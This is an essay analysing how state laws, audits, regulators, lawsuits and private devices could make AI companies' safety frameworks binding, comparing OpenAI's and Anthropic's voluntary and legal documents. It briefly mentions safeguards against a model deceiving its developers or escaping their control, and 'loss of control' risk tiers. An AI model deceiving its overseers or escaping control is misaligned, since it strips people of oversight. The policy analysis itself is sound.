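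The federal government could also release companies from their commitments. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, or where federal law overrides it. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. As Gallagher notes, it proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent checks, so the change would have freed every company at once. In June, Anthropic argued that Congress should override state law only if it passed federal rules at least as strong as the strictest measures Anthropic was proposing.

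### Does the law reward thin frameworks?

All three states can penalise a company for breaking a promise, but would find it much harder to penalise one for writing a vague promise. The attorney general can check whether a company encrypted its model weights by June as promised, but has little to check if the company committed only to "appropriate" security. A company's lawyers will therefore want the legal document to contain as few precise promises as possible.

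OpenAI's two documents show some of this effect. OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and describes it as its official framework under SB 53.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| A model at the highest level of danger | OpenAI halts development until it has specified the safeguards | An explicit bar on deployment only, if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
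| Safeguards | Separate requirements for High and Critical | "Appropriate" safeguards, with no list for each tier |
| A rival with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own | No such clause |
| Manipulation | Not tracked | Covered, but without defined tiers |
| Smallest disaster covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
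| Changes | No promise to list them all | Reasons for material changes within 30 days |

The legal document is weaker on the most important promise, the duty to halt. It is also vaguer about outside experts, whom OpenAI says it "may" consult, and it calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. But it covers smaller disasters and has no competitor clause. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards because of a rival, the document would still require it to find the remaining risk acceptable, though OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

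Anthropic's case is more awkward because it had campaigned for the law. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic said the bill would make companies "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks", and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of what it already did. In December 2025, days before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Anthropic wrote that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning such practices, but that its own Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Two months later, it dropped the pause commitment from that policy. Anthropic explained the change publicly, but by its own account of the two documents, the law didn't require it to.

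Gallagher found the compliance framework much thinner than the voluntary policy, because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the framework also covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, and harmful manipulation, for which the voluntary policy has no thresholds. But if Gallagher is right, California can't directly enforce Anthropic's firmest promise, which is to keep its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do.

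There are innocent reasons for having two documents. The laws define catastrophe in their own way, which OpenAI gives as one of its reasons, and they apply only above a certain amount of computing power. A company can also use a voluntary policy to try out ideas that may not work. But having two documents lets a company weaken its most detailed promises without changing the document it has offered to the regulator.

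SB 53 may still cover the voluntary policies. It defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to assess, manage and reduce catastrophic risks, and both voluntary policies seem to fit. The attorney general could argue that a company can't choose which of its policies counts. OpenAI's legal document even refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company decides on releases. The companies would reply that the law requires one framework and that they have named it.

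The ban on false statements is more promising because it covers whatever a company says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI stopped running a test from its voluntary policy but claimed it was still doing so, it could be breaking the law. But a company that openly drops a promise hasn't lied, unless it never meant to keep it.

New York may be the first state to test how little detail a safety framework can contain. Its law requires detail and California's doesn't, although Morrison Foerster describes the two states' requirements as identical. New York is setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services that can write rules and request more information. That office could reasonably object to a framework that offers only "appropriate measures" on every point.

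### What the Illinois audits will check

Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). AI companies backed the bill, which passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5 (Governing, 2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

The terms are stricter than those of most voluntary reviews. The auditor gets unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must describe any material failures to comply and assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, with any justified redactions.

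But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its framework and the law's other requirements, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good. Gallagher expects Anthropic would pass an audit of its compliance document because the company wrote it to be easy to comply with. The chemical industry had much the same problem with auditors who checked companies' systems instead of their emissions.

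### How SB 53 applies to the February complaint

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex shows how an enforcement case might go. OpenAI hadn't yet published its separate legal document, so the group relied on the safeguards in the Preparedness Framework.

California would have had to show that OpenAI failed to comply with its own framework. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith wouldn't have protected OpenAI, because it applies only to false or misleading statements. A court would have had to decide whether the safeguards for a High cyber model also depended on the model's autonomy. SB 53 has no rule for reading an unclear framework. Courts often read unclear contract wording against the party that drafted it, and that would make sense here too, because the company could have written its framework more clearly.

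A charge of misleading the public would have been weaker, because OpenAI could have argued that it had disclosed the problem in good faith, even though it did so only on page 29 of its safety report.

Even if the state had won, OpenAI would have owed at most $1 million per violation and could have kept selling the model. The Midas Project couldn't have brought the case itself.

The same complaint would be harder to bring today. OpenAI's new legal document has a similar tier for hacking, but doesn't link it to safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or escaping their control. A company just accused over a precise promise has an obvious motive not to make the same promise again, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for the omission.

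### Deception, investors and unfair business practices

Older laws apply to what a company says, even in a voluntary document. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios reported that it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month.

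A subpoena isn't a finding that a company did anything wrong. If the agency did find deception, it usually couldn't fine the company for a first offence. But it could obtain an order, which typically lasts 20 years, and fine the company for breaking it. The order could make a voluntary promise binding, for example by requiring the company to run the tests it had claimed to run and to let an outsider check them.

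However, a company commits deception only if its words and conduct don't match, and it is often easier to change the words than the conduct. A company that openly drops a promise before it stops keeping it has a good defence against a deception claim, and one that says only that it "aims" to test its models has an even stronger one.

Under securities law, investors can sue if the documents for a share sale contain a material falsehood or leave out something important. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in November that it had met its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, so it now has a financial reason to describe its position accurately. But investors can recover only their own losses, and a company can protect itself by warning them that its safety policies may change.

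On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits asked a San Francisco court to block Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal. They are relying on California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. Private parties who sue under California's main unfair competition law normally have to show that they lost money or property, which is hard when the catastrophe hasn't happened. I also worry about the use of executives' warnings, because it gives companies a reason to stop being candid about danger.

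A customer who lost money might have a better chance with a narrower suit over a breach of SB 53, because California law allows suits over business practices that another law forbids. Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York and Illinois AI laws expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California's does not. A court could still decide that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general.

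### The government can punish a company that leaves a voluntary scheme

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could take a model off the market without a safety law. President Trump's order that month set up a voluntary review of models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argued that this amounted to licensing in practice.

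A company would suffer far more from losing its best products for 19 days than from a $1 million fine. Companies that remember Anthropic's experience will hesitate to refuse the government early access, even though the scheme is officially voluntary.

But this pressure ties a company to what officials want, which may have little to do with its own safety commitments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework, so outsiders can't tell what a company has to do to satisfy it, or whether two companies get the same treatment. A company could also escape the pressure by winning over the right officials, and a new administration could drop the arrangement.

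### Private devices that raise the cost of leaving

Companies could bind themselves without waiting for lawmakers. The table shows how far each device has got.

| Device | Status in December 2026 | Who would enforce it | How a company could get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Governments have testing agreements with some companies; a duty to keep a whole framework would go further | The customer or government | Renegotiate, or let the contract end |
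| Forfeitable bond | An idea; no framework or pact described so far includes one | An independent trustee | Let the bond expire |
| Notice before a change | Absent from OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies | A court or regulator, if a law or contract required it | Wait out the notice |
| Insurance | None of the three state laws requires it | The insurer | Go without cover |
| Outside audit | Promised under the White House accord; compulsory in Illinois from 2028 | The auditor reports, and others have to act | Choose a lenient auditor or a narrow scope |
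| Whistleblower protection | Law in California and Illinois | Courts and state officials | Keep the people who know outside the protected group |

A large customer could write safeguards into its contract with an AI company. A hospital group or a government department might, for example, require the company to keep a particular filter running and give six months' notice before weakening its safety framework. If the company broke either term, the customer could cancel or claim damages. But the public couldn't enforce the contract, and most customers care more about price and reliability than about dangers to other people. Government buyers have the best reason to ask for such terms and the most bargaining power.

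A bond could make a breach expensive without a new law. Suppose that skipping a safeguard would let a company release a model a month early and earn an extra $200 million. A $1 million fine wouldn't change its decision. But if it had placed $500 million with a trustee, skipping the safeguard would lose it money on average whenever the chance of forfeiting the bond was above 40%. The trustee would need a clear test, such as whether the company released a model before an agreed evaluator had signed off, because a vague promise would lead only to an argument over who should get the money. The company would also have to be willing to post the bond, and outsiders could judge from that how much it trusted its own promise.

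Notice periods are less burdensome and would fit easily into the state laws, which now allow a company to explain a change after making it. Lawmakers could require 90 days' notice of any change that weakens a safeguard, and let companies strengthen their rules at once. If a rival released a model without safeguards in March, a company that wanted to loosen its own rules in response would have to wait until June. Regulators, customers and employees would have time to object, and the company couldn't rewrite a rule to suit a model it was about to release.

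Insurance works only if a company has to buy it, as American nuclear operators do. A rich AI company could otherwise pay for ordinary accidents itself. If a law made insurance compulsory, insurers would have a reason to inspect safeguards and charge careless companies more. But they have no history of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and would probably cap payouts well below the damage that the state laws are meant to prevent.

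### Employees can report some broken promises, but not all

Only insiders can see whether companies keep many of their promises, so protecting those insiders makes every other mechanism work better. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and show the reports to directors every quarter.

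An employee who is punished after making a report can sue, and only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, to a higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

But the law covers only reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public, or of a violation of SB 53. Breaking a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy may not qualify. An employee who noticed that OpenAI had skipped a test from the Preparedness Framework would have to work out which document the promise was in to know whether the law covered a report. According to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its voluntary policy, but the reports go to the company.

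California also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to the Assembly's analysis, although companies may rely on contractors for testing and security. Engineers without safety duties are protected only by the state's general whistleblower law. New York's AI law has no whistleblower protections.

### The case against binding companies too early

Critics of strict rules worry that lawmakers will lock in today's methods. Gallagher recounts the policy writer Dean Ball's argument that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that SB 53 is arguably better for leaving them open. Anthropic has asked for flexible federal standards for the same reason. OpenAI's recent history supports this concern. It devised many of its current training safeguards only after the Hugging Face breach, so a law based on its 2025 framework would have missed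 most of them.

This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but it doesn't apply equally to every promise. A minimum standard wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from adding safeguards after the breach. Rules about honesty, auditor access and advance notice of changes don't go out of date when someone invents a better test.

The evidence that legal force leads to weaker promises is stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their most demanding commitments out of the documents they wrote for regulators. If the attorney general could also enforce the voluntary policies, the companies might cut commitments from those too, and outsiders would lose a useful account of what each company thinks it ought to do. A legislature could reduce this risk by enforcing a strict minimum and being more lenient about promises that go beyond it, for example by requiring only that a company publicly explain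 why it departed from them.

Fewer companies might also volunteer. That matters more for pacts, which companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did with the EU code, than for laws that cover every large developer. But early volunteers helped make these laws possible. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. New York's legislature cited the companies' frameworks as an industry best practice when it made them compulsory. If a law in 2023 had threatened heavy penalties for breaking a framework, some companies might never have published one for others to copy.

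With a dozen frameworks to learn from, the harder problem is deciding who should write the standards. Companies have the expertise but also an interest in easy rules, and legislators lack the time and technical staff to keep rewriting the standards. Gallagher suggests copying financial accounting, in which an independent board of experts writes the rules that American companies must follow and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government set the outcomes it wants and license private bodies to compete over how to achieve them.

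A version of the second idea has reached Congress. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, according to DLA Piper (2026), and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. Competition between auditors could improve their methods, but it could also reward the most lenient one, because developers would choose whom to hire. The government would need to be willing to revoke licences and have enough experts of its own to know when it should.
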